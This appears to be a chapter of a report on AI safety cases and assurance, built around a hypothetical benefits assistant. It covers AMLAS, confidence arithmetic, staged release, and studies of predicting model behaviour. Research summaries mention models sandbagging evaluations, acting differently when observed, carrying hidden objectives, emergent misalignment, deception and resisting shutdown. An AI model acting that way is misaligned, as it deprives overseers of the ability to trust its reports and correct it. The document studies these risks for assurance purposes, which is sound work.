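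A good case also records defeaters, which are reasons to doubt part of the argument. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, distinguish three types. Suppose the supplier claims that the assistant will give correct answers next year and offers the 95% score as evidence. A live trial full of wrong answers would rebut the claim. Near-copies of the test questions in the training set would undermine the evidence. A change in the rules would undercut the inference from the score to the claim, because the score would still be accurate, but only for the old rules. Much of what a judge learns from studying generalisation is of this third type.

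Somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. British regulation uses the principle "as low as reasonably practicable", under which the person responsible can stop reducing a risk when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The agency would have to check every deadline against the official database, because the check is cheap, but it might be able to justify not having a caseworker read every reply.

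### Building the case during training

Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building a safety case while engineers are still developing the learned component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) published the first version as guidance. AMLAS has six stages, covering the scope of the case, the safety requirements, the data, the training, the verification and the deployment. Each stage produces evidence and a section of the argument. If the team finds a problem at one stage, it may have to return to an earlier one.

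Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with a camera system that detects stop signs for a self-driving car. They derive the requirements for safe detection from the car's speed and braking. When a stop sign is within 80 metres on the car's path, the system must detect it in 95% of video frames. False detections must occur in fewer than 1% of frames, and the system must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

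Engineers must turn these requirements into something they can measure on a model. The example uses mean average precision, a score that combines missed signs, false alarms and errors of position, and sets a minimum of 0.90. A combined score can hide a bad result on one part, so the team must also show that a model above 0.90 meets all three original requirements. The model's score must also stay above 0.90 across listed levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. These levels give 1,728 combinations, and the data requirements call for examples of every one that could occur.

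AMLAS requires the data to be relevant to the place of use, accurate, balanced between categories, and complete. In the example, the pictures come from Germany, so the team removes signs that do not exist on British roads. It also adds artificial pictures of heavy rain because the original set has too few. The team verifies the model on a separate set of deliberately difficult pictures kept from the developers. When the car's hardware requires a compressed version of the model, the team repeats the verification on that version.

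Other teams have applied AMLAS to real components. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) works through the method for a pedestrian emergency-braking system. The full process produces 34 pieces of evidence. A team that used AMLAS for a prostate cancer tool found a hazard after deployment that its original analysis had missed. The tool could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the diseased tissue. This is a good reason to continue the hazard analysis once a system is in use.

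The method doesn't transfer easily to the benefits assistant. Paterson and colleagues say they are mainly concerned with traditional components such as image classifiers, not large language models. Nobody can list every way of describing a housing problem as a team can list levels of fog. The agency also cannot apply the data tests to the pretraining of another company's general-purpose model, but it can apply them to the supplier's 20,000 answers, where checking for balance would immediately show the shortage of eviction examples.

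### A case for the benefits assistant

Suppose the agency narrows what it wants to approve. The main claim is that, for the next six months, the assistant is acceptably safe for general questions about housing and disability benefits, with no access to claimants' records and with all questions about eviction or violence going straight to caseworkers. The argument might rest on these premises:

| Premise | Main evidence | Does it rest on a claim about training or generalisation? |
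|---|---|---|
| The agency has identified the serious hazards | FMEA and STPA with caseworkers and housing charities | Partly: the list draws on what training rewarded |
| Serious mistakes are rare on familiar questions | Newly marked questions with no near-copies in training | Yes: performance carries over to new examples of the same kind |
| The assistant follows new guidance when rules change | Tests with altered limits and deadlines | Yes: it learned to read the guidance, and will do so for changes nobody tested |
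| It refers hard questions instead of guessing | The revised reward and a marked sample of hard questions | Yes: the new reward removed the habit |
| Fine-tuning did not damage its wider behaviour | The same broad tests before and after each stage | Yes: those tests would reveal the change |
| Eviction and violence questions reach a caseworker | Tests of the routing system | Yes, if a learned model does the routing |
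| The assistant cannot open or change records | Review of software permissions | No |
| Caseworkers answer referrals in time | Staffing and response records | No |

The agency can check the premises marked "no" much as it would for any other computer system. For the other premises, the evidence comes from a limited number of cases, but the premise covers many more. Writing the premises out also shows which of them each piece of knowledge supports. For instance, a description of the reward supports the premise about referrals but gives almost no evidence about whether the assistant will follow new guidance.

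### How small doubts add up

If every premise is necessary, a doubt about any one of them is a doubt about the conclusion. Take just three, and suppose the agency has a 5% doubt that mistakes on familiar questions are rare, a 10% doubt that the assistant follows new guidance and a 10% doubt that it refers hard questions. The confidence this guarantees is:

1 − (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.10) = 0.75

The calculation assumes the worst case, in which no two premises are ever false together, so the doubts add up. If the premises were independent, the confidence would be 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 77%. If the doubts overlapped as much as possible, it would be 90%. Some overlap is likely, since one badly run training process could make several premises false, but the agency cannot count on it. In the worst case, eight premises with a doubt of 5% each would give only 60% confidence.

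Barrett and colleagues applied this arithmetic in February 2025 to an argument that a frontier model (one of the most advanced general-purpose models) could not help anyone carry out serious cyberattacks. They used Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. The method is to check that an argument is logically complete, then search for defeaters, and finally assess any remaining doubts.

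They examined a small part of the argument, which claims that a company could detect a new type of attack and take its model offline within seven days. This requires detecting the attack within one day, revising the safety case within five more, and shutting the model down within one more day. Each step depends on evidence and on an assumption that the evidence reflects real conditions. A further assumption, that no time passes between the steps, brings the number of components to seven. One defeater was evidence that staff under pressure would not follow the emergency procedure, even if it had worked well in a test.

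To be 95% confident in this one claim, the company would need about 99.3% confidence in every component. With illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80% for the evidence behind the three steps, and some doubt about the assumptions, confidence in the claim was 20% if the components were independent, and could be as low as zero if they were not. A full safety case would be much larger. If it had 70 necessary components, each would need about 99.93% confidence for the whole case to reach 95%.

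These numbers shouldn't be taken as measurements of safety. Stating a necessary premise that had been left out lowers the total, so a careful case can look worse than a careless one. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves recommend using the totals mainly to compare arguments or find weak points. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 took a negative view of calculating confidence and only one took a positive view.

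The arithmetic is still useful for deciding what to improve. Adding an alternative safeguard makes the argument stronger, unlike adding a premise. For example, a claimant might get the right deadline if either the assistant states it correctly or ordinary software adds it from the official database. If each has a 10% chance of failing and the failures are independent, both will fail 1% of the time. Independence is more plausible with this software than with a second language model, because the software was not trained on the archive.

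Assurance 2.0 also weighs evidence by how much it changes confidence in a claim, and more of the same evidence may change it very little. Suppose the agency is 50% confident that the assistant reads the savings limit from the guidance. An assistant that had memorised the old limit would do just as well on another thousand archived questions as one that reads the guidance, so a good score leaves the agency's confidence at 50%. A test with a changed limit can tell the two apart. If an assistant that reads the guidance has a 95% chance of passing and one that memorised the old limit has a 5% chance, a pass raises the agency's confidence to 95%.

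### Two demands on developers' safety cases

A safety argument based on tests can look strong because it leaves its weakest premises unstated. In *Declare and Justify* (November 2024), Barnett and Thiergart proposed that developers be required to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, justify them and submit them to outside experts. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI.

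Barnett and Thiergart list three assumptions behind a test of an existing model's dangerous abilities. The assumptions are that the evaluators have considered all the relevant ways the model could cause harm, that a model that fails the test task could not do the dangerous one, and that the evaluators have brought out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart think these might be justifiable when the danger is a person misusing the model, because experts can work out what such a person would try. They see no clear way to justify them for a model acting on its own, which might find a method no human had thought of or deliberately do badly on the test. Claims about future models need seven further assumptions, including that warning signs will appear early enough for developers to stop.

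The demand to declare assumptions is easy to accept, and the agency could put it in its contract. But Barnett and Thiergart also propose that regulation should halt high-risk development when the justifications are inadequate. They believe that several assumptions cannot currently be justified, so such a rule could stop a good deal of frontier development. Whether this is a reason for or against the rule depends on how large one thinks the danger is.

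In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues published a critique of AI safety cases from the perspective of safety engineering. They welcome AI developers' interest in safety cases but argue that the ones developers produce lack much of what makes the method work elsewhere. Developers tend to write the case at the end, when deciding whether to release a model, and to argue that the model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe to use because of decisions made throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds into it are one part of the case.

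Feakins and colleagues want a safety case that begins before training and continues until the model is retired. They dislike having separate cases for pretraining and later work, because the stages affect each other. The case would record which hazards developers tried to remove through the choice of data, which they reduced later with further training or filters, and who accepted the remaining risk. Without this history, they warn, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision already made.

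This would help the benefits agency, because the record would show why the supplier chose satisfaction scores and what it did when it learned that they favoured guessing. But the comparison with engines has a weakness, because an engine designer can calculate how a thicker blade will behave, while a developer who removes dangerous documents from the training data, or adds examples of good conduct, has far less basis for predicting the result. A complete record of careful decisions proves that the developer was careful, but it supports a claim of safety only to the extent that someone knows how those decisions affected the model.

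### What a proof can establish

Formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a defined set, whereas a test checks only particular inputs.

Consider a tiny network that decides whether to send a message to a caseworker. It receives two numbers between 0 and 1, *a* for signs of urgency and *b* for signs of a routine question, and calculates:

score = 3 × the larger of 0 and (*a* − *b*)

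The message goes to a caseworker if the score is above 0.5. Suppose one message has *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.3, and the agency wants to know whether changing either number by up to 0.1 could alter the decision. The lowest possible *a* is 0.7 and the highest possible *b* is 0.4, so the difference is at least 0.3 and the score is at least 0.9. The network will therefore send every variation in this range to a caseworker. Testing individual variations could not establish this, because there are infinitely many of them.

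But the proof is about the two numbers rather than the people the agency cares about. If a claimant writes "bailiffs Thursday" and the software that produces the numbers gives the message an *a* of 0.1, the message does not reach a caseworker, even though the proof remains valid.

Paterson and colleagues address this gap in the AMLAS argument by requiring two justifications before a proof counts as evidence. One must show that the formal property captures the intent of the safety requirement, and the other that the mathematical model adequately represents both the network and its surroundings. In their stop-sign example, a tool can prove that artificial fog below a certain level (0.5 in an illustrative graph) will not cause a misclassification of any picture in the verification set. Someone still has to show that fog at 0.5 is thicker than any the car will normally meet, and that the formula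 for artificial fog matches how real fog affects the camera. The proof also covers only variations on the chosen pictures, not all possible roads.

Scale is another obstacle. Paterson and colleagues report that these techniques cannot yet handle many of the networks used in industry, and Feakins and colleagues expect them to struggle with general-purpose models. Specifying the required behaviour of a language model is an even greater problem, because nobody has a formula for requirements such as "does not mislead a frightened claimant".

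Proof is more promising for the conventional software around a model. The agency might commission a proof that the assistant's program can never send an instruction to the payment system, since the specification is short and the code is ordinary. But the proof would still rely on assumptions about how the office works. If staff start copying the assistant's answers into payment forms, its mistakes will reach the payment system by a route the proof didn't cover.

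### Whether assurance needs a theory of generalisation

Most of the premises in the agency's case generalise from tested situations to untested ones. Researchers disagree about whether such premises need a scientific theory of how training produces behaviour, or whether enough testing, a gradual release and careful monitoring can replace one.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues make a strong case for theory. Because of underspecification, a model that has behaved well so far may still behave badly under new conditions. They compare this to the history of the steam engine. Engineers built the early engines largely by trial and error. As they raised pressures and temperatures, fatal accidents led to government investigations in Britain and France, and engineers came to need thermodynamics to make the engines safe. Advanced AI may likewise create conditions far from anything in its training data.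 Other researchers have found that further training can easily undo a model's safety training, which suggests that current methods are shallow.

*We have no science of safe AI*, a report for policymakers by Janků, Reddel and colleagues, adds that present practice mostly reacts to problems, while a science could anticipate them. A theory would also save work. At present, any retraining puts earlier results in doubt, because nobody can say which changes are harmless. With a good theory, someone could tell the agency that adding 500 answers about new rules might affect the model's advice on savings but not its treatment of appeals, and the agency could focus its tests on savings.

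However, developers have reached today's capabilities with essentially no theory linking a network's structure to how it generalises, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge. Some critics think such an understanding may be impossible and would rather put the effort into safeguards and policy. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply that researchers have already found interpretable structure inside large models, but they concede that the level of understanding needed for safety may be out of reach. Singular learning theory, the best-developed candidate in their paper, mostly describes an idealised kind of learning, and they list reinforcement learning as an open challenge, so an agency that must make a decision this year cannot wait for such a theory.

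Pan and colleagues argue that, in the meantime, established reliability engineering provides a usable foundation for AI, although it needs new measurements and safeguards. The operator defines failure, states the conditions under which the system may be used, collects evidence under those conditions and watches for change, none of which requires knowing why the model behaves as it does. The aim is to keep failures detectable, limited in severity and recoverable.

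Suppose caseworkers check 200 randomly chosen replies a week and raise an alarm if six or more contain a serious mistake. If the true rate of serious mistakes is 1%, they will raise a false alarm about once every 60 weeks. If the rate rises to 3%, they have a 56% chance of catching the rise each week, and will take 1.8 weeks on average. At 100,000 questions a month, about 1,200 claimants would receive a seriously wrong answer before the alarm. If the agency had released the assistant to only a tenth of claimants, caseworkers checking the same number of replies would catch the problem just as quickly, and only about 120 claimants would be affected. The agency could then expand the service in steps, as long as the results stayed good.

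Random checks matter here because satisfied users rarely complain about wrong answers. Pan and colleagues also point out that incident reports cannot give a failure rate unless someone records how much people used the system. For example, twelve complaints could come from 1,000 replies or 100,000.

The dispute depends largely on whether people will notice failures while there is still time to act. They will notice many of the assistant's failures in time. For example, a caseworker can recognise a wrong savings limit in a sample, and the agency can repay the money. For failures like these, behavioural evidence and a staged release are enough, and insisting on a theory would deprive claimants of a useful service. Monitoring works much less well when the harm takes months to appear, when the people checking cannot recognise a bad answer, or when a model behaves differently under observation.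 It is weakest where a single failure would be catastrophic. A developer whose model might help someone make a biological weapon cannot learn the failure rate from a limited release.

In those cases the advocates of theory have the better argument, but the theory has not yet been developed. Until it is, developers and regulators can keep the system within conditions where someone would notice a failure and could repair the damage, and claim no more confidence than the evidence supports. Partial knowledge of training already helps with this. For example, it was possible to predict from the reward that the assistant would guess, without a general theory.

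The agency has applied the same reasoning by keeping evictions and violence away from the assistant. It could approve the rest for a tenth of claimants, provided the weekly check is in place and a named official can switch the assistant off. It should also write an expiry condition into the approval. Pan and colleagues treat evidence as expiring when the model, its tools or the documents it draws on change, so the approval would lapse if the supplier retrained the assistant before the six months were over.

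## Checking how well informed people predict model behaviour

The agency's safety case depends on people who can predict a model's behaviour from its training. People who understand training ought to be better at this, but that needs checking, because almost any failure is easy to explain afterwards.

### A result that researchers did not expect

Betley, Evans and colleagues found that training a model on insecure code can make it broadly misaligned. Before publishing, they asked AI researchers and safety researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, without revealing that they had already found one of them. The respondents rated the real result highly surprising. Evans told AXRP (2025), a podcast about AI safety, that people "really did not predict this kind of thing". In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Evans called the exercise "a little survey" and said he knew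 of no theory that had predicted the result.

A small, informal survey cannot measure how often experts are wrong. The team also asked about this result because it was strange, and nobody surveys researchers about the many fine-tuning runs that turn out as expected. The survey is good evidence that expertise did not help people predict this result, but weak evidence about how well experts predict model behaviour in general.

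The team had not predicted it either. They were studying whether models can describe their own habits, and had trained one to write insecure code for that purpose. When they asked the model to rate its own alignment from 0 to 100, it gave itself a low score. Betley wondered whether it really was misaligned and asked it some unrelated questions, such as which historical figures it would invite to dinner. Evans was sceptical at first and thought the training might just have broken the model, so the team ran comparisons to rule that out. Evans doesn't think the effect was hard to discover, and suspects that the original GPT-4 would have shown it too. Researchers had lacked a reason to ask a model trained on code about other subjects.

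### Choosing between two research ideas

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested experts more formally. Each question described two research ideas, such as two methods of getting round a model's safeguards, and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. The team recruited 25 experts in language processing, five for each of five topics, and gave them 45 pairs of ideas from conference papers. The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair.

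The majority vote of the five specialists was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about the same as chance. Wen and colleagues had fine-tuned a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and given it a tool for finding older papers, and it was right on 29 pairs (64.4%).

With only 45 pairs, each percentage is uncertain by about 15 points either way, so the specialists may have been somewhat better than chance. The pairs were also a difficult subset. On the full set of 1,585 pairs, the fine-tuned system was right 77% of the time. Counting only the best specialist on each topic raises the human score to 60.0%, but the team identified those specialists from their answers to the same questions, which an agency choosing an expert in advance couldn't do.

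The votes also suggest that the specialists had little basis for their predictions. If five people each have a 60% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, their majority vote is right 68% of the time. Pooling opinions should therefore have helped if the specialists had even modest skill and did not share the same misconceptions. Their individual votes matched the majority 75.1% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if five people tossed coins. The coin-toss figure is above 50% because a majority always contains at least three of the five votes.

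Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of past experiments raised its score from about 52% to 77%. Fine-tuning it instead on its own written reasoning, keeping only reasoning that had led to the right answer, produced a score of 48%. Random guessing would score 25%, because a model had to pick the right idea both before and after the two ideas swapped places. Researchers rarely get so much feedback on their predictions, since few see the results of 6,000 comparisons and fewer still write down a prediction before each one.

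More recent models do reasonably well on a related task without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (October 2026), Bansal, Pareja and colleagues had AI models propose 288 changes to programs for eight machine-learning tasks. They ran the changes, which gave 269 usable results, and asked five leading models to predict the new scores. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an R² of 0.49, which means that its predictions and the real outcomes shared about half their variation. It was right 82% of the time about whether a change would help or hurt. Its R² was 0.94 on a task about detecting toxic comments but only 0.39 on one about recognising dog breeds, so success on one task didn't reliably indicate success on another. The study did not test people, so it can't show whether an expert would have done better.

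Bansal and colleagues report that all five models underestimated the size of the changes. When a score really changed by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted a change of about 1.2 on average, a ratio of 0.61. This is less of a fault than it sounds, because a forecaster who is unsure ought to keep predictions close to the average. Someone using the predictions needs to know the reverse, which is how large the real change tends to be for a given prediction:

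R² / ratio = 0.49 / 0.61 ≈ 0.80

When Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 1, the real gain averaged about 0.8, so by this measure its predictions were slightly too large. But the largest changes, which matter most for safety, were bigger than it predicted.

More technical detail does not always improve a forecast. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) asked language models to predict how scores would develop during training runs. Across all data sources combined, no model clearly beat the assumption that the latest score would stay the same. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the full context of a run raised its error by 27% compared with giving it the scores alone. Replacing the description of a run's settings with one from a different task made no measurable difference, so the models apparently got nothing useful from the description. When scores were flat, the models tended to predict improvements that did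 not happen.

The agency can apply the same check to its own experts. If a supplier's engineer predicts next year's error rate from a detailed account of the training, the prediction should at least be more accurate than assuming this year's rate will continue.

### Predicting misalignment from training data

Picking the better of two methods is only loosely related to judging whether a model is safe. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sets a task much closer to the agency's. The forecaster sees a description of a model, a set of fine-tuning data and a named failure mode, such as deception, and must give the probability that training on the data will make the failure clearly more common, and by more than harmless fine-tuning would. To find the right answers, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 failure modes with multiple-choice questions.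 They reserved the five most capable models and some of the datasets for the final test of 426 cases.

Each forecaster's score is the chance that it gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen case in which the failure appeared than to a randomly chosen case in which it did not. Guessing gives 0.5. Leading AI models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when simply asked for a forecast. Models asked to predict the effect of training on themselves scored 0.448, so they showed no special insight into how they would change.

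A more structured method scored 0.801. One AI model searched the dataset for harmful patterns and wrote a report, and another rated how consistently the data encouraged the named failure. The highest such rating across all failure modes measured how strongly the data encouraged bad behaviour in general. A simple statistical formula then combined these two ratings with how often the failure had appeared in earlier training runs and how often the model already showed it.

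Ranking cases well isn't the same as giving accurate probabilities. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average of:

(forecast probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the failure appears and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. Failures appeared in about 22% of the test cases, and a forecaster who said 22% every time would score 0.22 × 0.78, or about 0.17. The structured method scored 0.134. GPT-5.6 Sol received the same four pieces of information and combined them itself. It ranked the cases almost as well, with a ranking score of 0.785, but its Brier score was 0.206, worse than saying 22% every time. A human expert could have the same weakness, ranking the datasets correctly by risk while greatly misjudging how risky they are.

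The formula relied almost entirely on the measure of bad behaviour in general to predict new cases. Chen and colleagues included this measure because of earlier research on emergent misalignment, a result that had surprised experts. This is good evidence that technical knowledge can improve prediction once somebody has made the relevant discovery.

The study covers only fine-tuning on sets of 1,000 examples, and a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open conversation. It also had no human forecasters to compare with the AI ones. Its most important limit is that each question named the failure to look for, whereas nobody could have told researchers what to look for before the insecure-code experiment.

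### Extending a model's successes too far

Officials who decide where to use a model often try a few questions and judge from the answers how it will do on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind these judgements the human generalisation function. It takes a question and the model's answer, and returns a person's belief about whether the model will answer another question correctly.

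One study collected 18,972 judgements from people recruited online, about questions from 79 kinds of task. Each person estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people kept their original estimate. A small language model trained on the judgements predicted that people would revise their estimate 46% of the time after seeing a wrong answer and 32% of the time after seeing a right one.

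A stronger model can do worse in use if its successes lead people to overestimate what else it can do. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic. A stronger model can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user who sees the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. The same user sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem and assumes it can do all mathematics. If the user gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it gets a third of them wrong.

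After watching the assistant correctly explain a complicated rule about backdated claims, an official at the agency could easily make the mistake of trusting it to add up three weekly payments, because that is much easier for a person.

Vafa and colleagues also looked for this effect in eight real models. A model scores higher on their measure when people are confident about the answers it gets right and doubtful about those it gets wrong. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. When a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the best, 0.392. These high-stakes scores are very close, and they are based on the small language model's imitation of the survey answers rather than on real users' decisions. The arithmetic example proves that the reversal is possible, but the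 measurements are only modest evidence that it was happening in 2024, and both models and people's experience of them have changed since.

Later work suggests that practice on a particular model helps in predicting its behaviour. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) trained computer programs to make such forecasts, using records of a model's behaviour. For one small model, their predictions of how consistently it would repeat its answers when run again had a rank correlation of 0.740 with the truth. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, given the same records but not this training, scored 0.224 and 0.267. The trained programs were also better, by a smaller margin, at predicting how far an answer would change if part of the input changed. People may learn differently, but the result is a reason to consult caseworkers who have marked hundreds of the assistant's answers as well as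 engineers who know how such models work in general.

### Familiarity and concern

Other studies examine whether people who know more about AI safety worry more about AI. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics. The survey included questions about instrumental convergence, the idea that intelligent agents tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is. For example, an assistant whose only goal is to answer questions has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not answer any more questions afterwards. 63% of the experts had never heard of the idea or had only heard of it. The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but this is the share who knew it fairly well or well.

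Experts who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. The correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for about 5% of the variation in the answers (0.23 squared).

Even a strong correlation would not show that the knowledge caused the concern. People who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Working in AI safety could also lead to both, since the job teaches the vocabulary and attracts people who take the risks seriously. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that people overstate the risks was about 1.6, compared with about 3.3 for everyone else. Suppose they also scored 1.8 points higher on familiarity, and that familiarity and concern were completely unrelated within each group. With invented but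 plausible figures for familiarity, the difference between the groups would still produce a correlation of:

0.09 × 0.91 × 1.8 × (−1.7) / (1.3 × 1.2) ≈ −0.16

The first two numbers are the shares of the two groups, the next two are the gaps between the groups in familiarity and agreement, and the last two are the standard deviations. About ten people could therefore account for most of the correlation. Only around 10% of the experts Field contacted replied, and those interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply.

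Field's survey also included a small experiment, which is better evidence about cause. Experts rated the same statements before and after reading one of four randomly assigned texts, three warnings about advanced technology and an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly, but there was no clear effect. Learning more could still change people's minds, because reading a short passage is very different from years of study and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey.

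By contrast, a larger study, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), found that academic AI experts saw less risk and more benefit in AI than the public did. It compared 119 experts with 1,110 members of the public on 71 possible developments in AI. The two studies' results don't contradict each other, because expertise in AI is different from familiarity with safety theory and the studies asked about different risks. But an agency cannot assume that a knowledgeable adviser will be cautious.

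Concern can also depend on how a question presents a risk. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, asked 139 students, most of them in computing, to rate 12 named risks, such as loss of privacy, from 1 to 5. The students then rated the risk of ten uses of AI that raised similar problems without naming them. The average was 3.70 for the named risks and 2.98 for the scenarios. Privacy, for instance, scored 3.98 by name but 3.14 when the students read about a smart-home assistant that learns its users' habits. Averaging the published ratings for each group of students reveals a further pattern:

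| Students | Named risks | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science (48) | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Data science or analytics (68) | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Other subjects (23) | 3.1 | 3.1 |

The computing students expressed more concern than other students about the named risks, but did not rate the scenarios as significantly riskier. They were also more willing to adopt the technology. Yu and colleagues conclude that these students underappreciate risk in practice. This may be true, but a particular smart-home device could be less dangerous than "privacy" as a whole, and the scenarios have no correct ratings to compare with the students' answers. Only 23 students came from other subjects, and many of them had joined through friends. The safest conclusion is that someone who can name a risk may still fail to notice it in a description that doesn't mention it.

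None of these three surveys measured whether anyone's predictions came true, so worried and relaxed experts could be equally bad at predicting what a model will do.

### Knowing what to check

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams of experts to find it. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed.

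This is encouraging evidence that skilled people can work out what a model has learned if they have enough access. It cannot show how much the training data contributed, because the successful teams could also inspect the model's internals. The comparison group was a single team, so differences in skill or luck could also have affected the result. The teams also knew there was something to look for, which an agency assessing an ordinary product would not know.

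Wen and colleagues' specialists had to predict a result from a description alone, whereas the auditors could form a suspicion, test it and drop it if it was wrong. Knowledge of training can be very useful for choosing what to check, even when it is too imprecise to predict what the check will find.

Suppose an official thinks there is only a 5% chance that the assistant has learned to discourage people from appealing. A test would take two days of caseworkers' time and would catch the fault 80% of the time if it existed. Catching it before launch would save 100 days of correcting decisions. The average saving from the test is:

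0.05 × 0.80 × 100 = 4 days

The test is worth running, although the official expects it to find nothing and is probably right. Someone who had never thought about what a model can learn from an archive would not have put the test on the list. A judge's record of correct predictions therefore understates the value of technical understanding, because it leaves out the tests this understanding led people to run.

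### Recording predictions before tests

The agency can find out how well its advisers predict the assistant's behaviour by asking them to write down their predictions before each important test. Each prediction should include a probability, a likely range for the result and a brief reason. Advisers should write them separately, so that the most senior person doesn't influence the others. Predictions from a few caseworkers with no technical training, and from a simple rule such as "the same as last time", would be useful for comparison.

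Suppose a technical adviser gives an 80% chance that the assistant will answer more than half of the 200 hard test questions from the trial instead of referring them to a caseworker, and the supplier gives a 10% chance. If the assistant answers 150, the adviser's Brier score is (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, and the supplier's is (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81. The adviser's lower score is much better on this test, but anyone who gives an 80% chance should expect to be wrong one time in five.

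It takes about 200 yes-or-no predictions to have a good chance of distinguishing an adviser who is right 60% of the time from one who is guessing. Asking 20 people about the same ten tests would produce 200 predictions but would not be enough, because one unusual result could make most of them wrong together. For the first year or two, the agency should treat the scores as rough feedback for its advisers and not use them to decide whom to trust.

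The written predictions are useful sooner for spotting surprises. Suppose every adviser expects the assistant to give the wrong appeal deadline in 1% to 3% of cases, and the test finds 8%. Without a written record, people may decide afterwards that they had expected about 8%. The record lets the agency see that its advisers misunderstood something about the assistant. The agency should then recheck the other parts of the safety case that rely on the same reasoning. It should also do so if the test finds no wrong deadlines in a sample large enough to make a 1% rate implausible, because a result that is better than anyone can explain may mean that the test is faulty.

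## Teaching policymakers and other non-specialists

The agency's advisers can read about how the supplier trained the benefits assistant and use that to make predictions. The officials who sign the approval, and the politicians who write the rules those officials follow, usually don't have the time or background to do this. Many also start with a picture of AI that leads them to ask the wrong questions.

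ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of AI far more capable than people, has briefed many UK parliamentarians. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, leticiagarcia (2025), one of its policy advisers, estimated that 80–85% of those briefed were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using a chatbot for simple tasks such as help with a speech. When the conversation turned to losing control of AI, some assumed that an engineer must have programmed any behaviour a system shows. Writing later as García Martínez, the same adviser reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that no engineer programs a model to deceive its users or resist being shut down.

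These are a campaigner's recollections and not a survey, so they can't show how common the belief is. People who agree to discuss the threat from AI may also differ from those who ignore the invitation.

Legislators can reasonably believe that somebody programmed the assistant to guess, because most software they have dealt with works that way. But a minister who believes this will ask for the wrong remedy, telling the supplier to delete the instruction or publish its source code. Nobody would find the guessing in the code, so the minister should instead ask how the supplier scored guesses and referrals.

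### Comparisons and the mistakes they invite

ControlAI answers this belief by saying that AI is "grown, not built". The phrase corrects it quickly, since people know that a gardener does not decide where each leaf goes. But it also wrongly suggests that a model, like a plant, develops by itself and keeps growing after it is sold. People at an AI company choose the data, the scoring and when to stop training. The OpenAI update that made ChatGPT more flattering followed a decision to add users' thumbs-up ratings to the reward, and someone who pictures a plant may not think to ask who made that decision. After release, a language model's parameters normally stay fixed until someone trains it again, although a product may save notes from past conversations and give them to the model as text.

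Legislators should also know that developers can make misbehaviour such as deception and resistance to shutdown rarer, even though nobody programmed it and developers cannot yet rule it out. Anthropic, for example, greatly reduced misbehaviour on one test by changing the training data. García Martínez attributes deception and resistance to shutdown to the fact that "even foremost experts do not know how to prevent such outcomes". This is right if preventing them means guaranteeing that they never happen, but it comes close to the mistaken view that nobody can do anything about them.

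"Autocomplete" compares a model to the phone feature that suggests the next word. The comparison describes pretraining almost exactly, and it explains why a model can write a fluent sentence about a form that does not exist. It is a poor description of a finished assistant. If the benefits assistant only continued text in the style of the archive, it would refer questions about as often as the caseworkers did, but training on satisfaction scores taught it to answer them. The comparison also implies that a model can only rearrange what people have already written, which is hard to reconcile with later models' results in research mathematics. It leaves out an agent's ability to take actions, such as deleting files.

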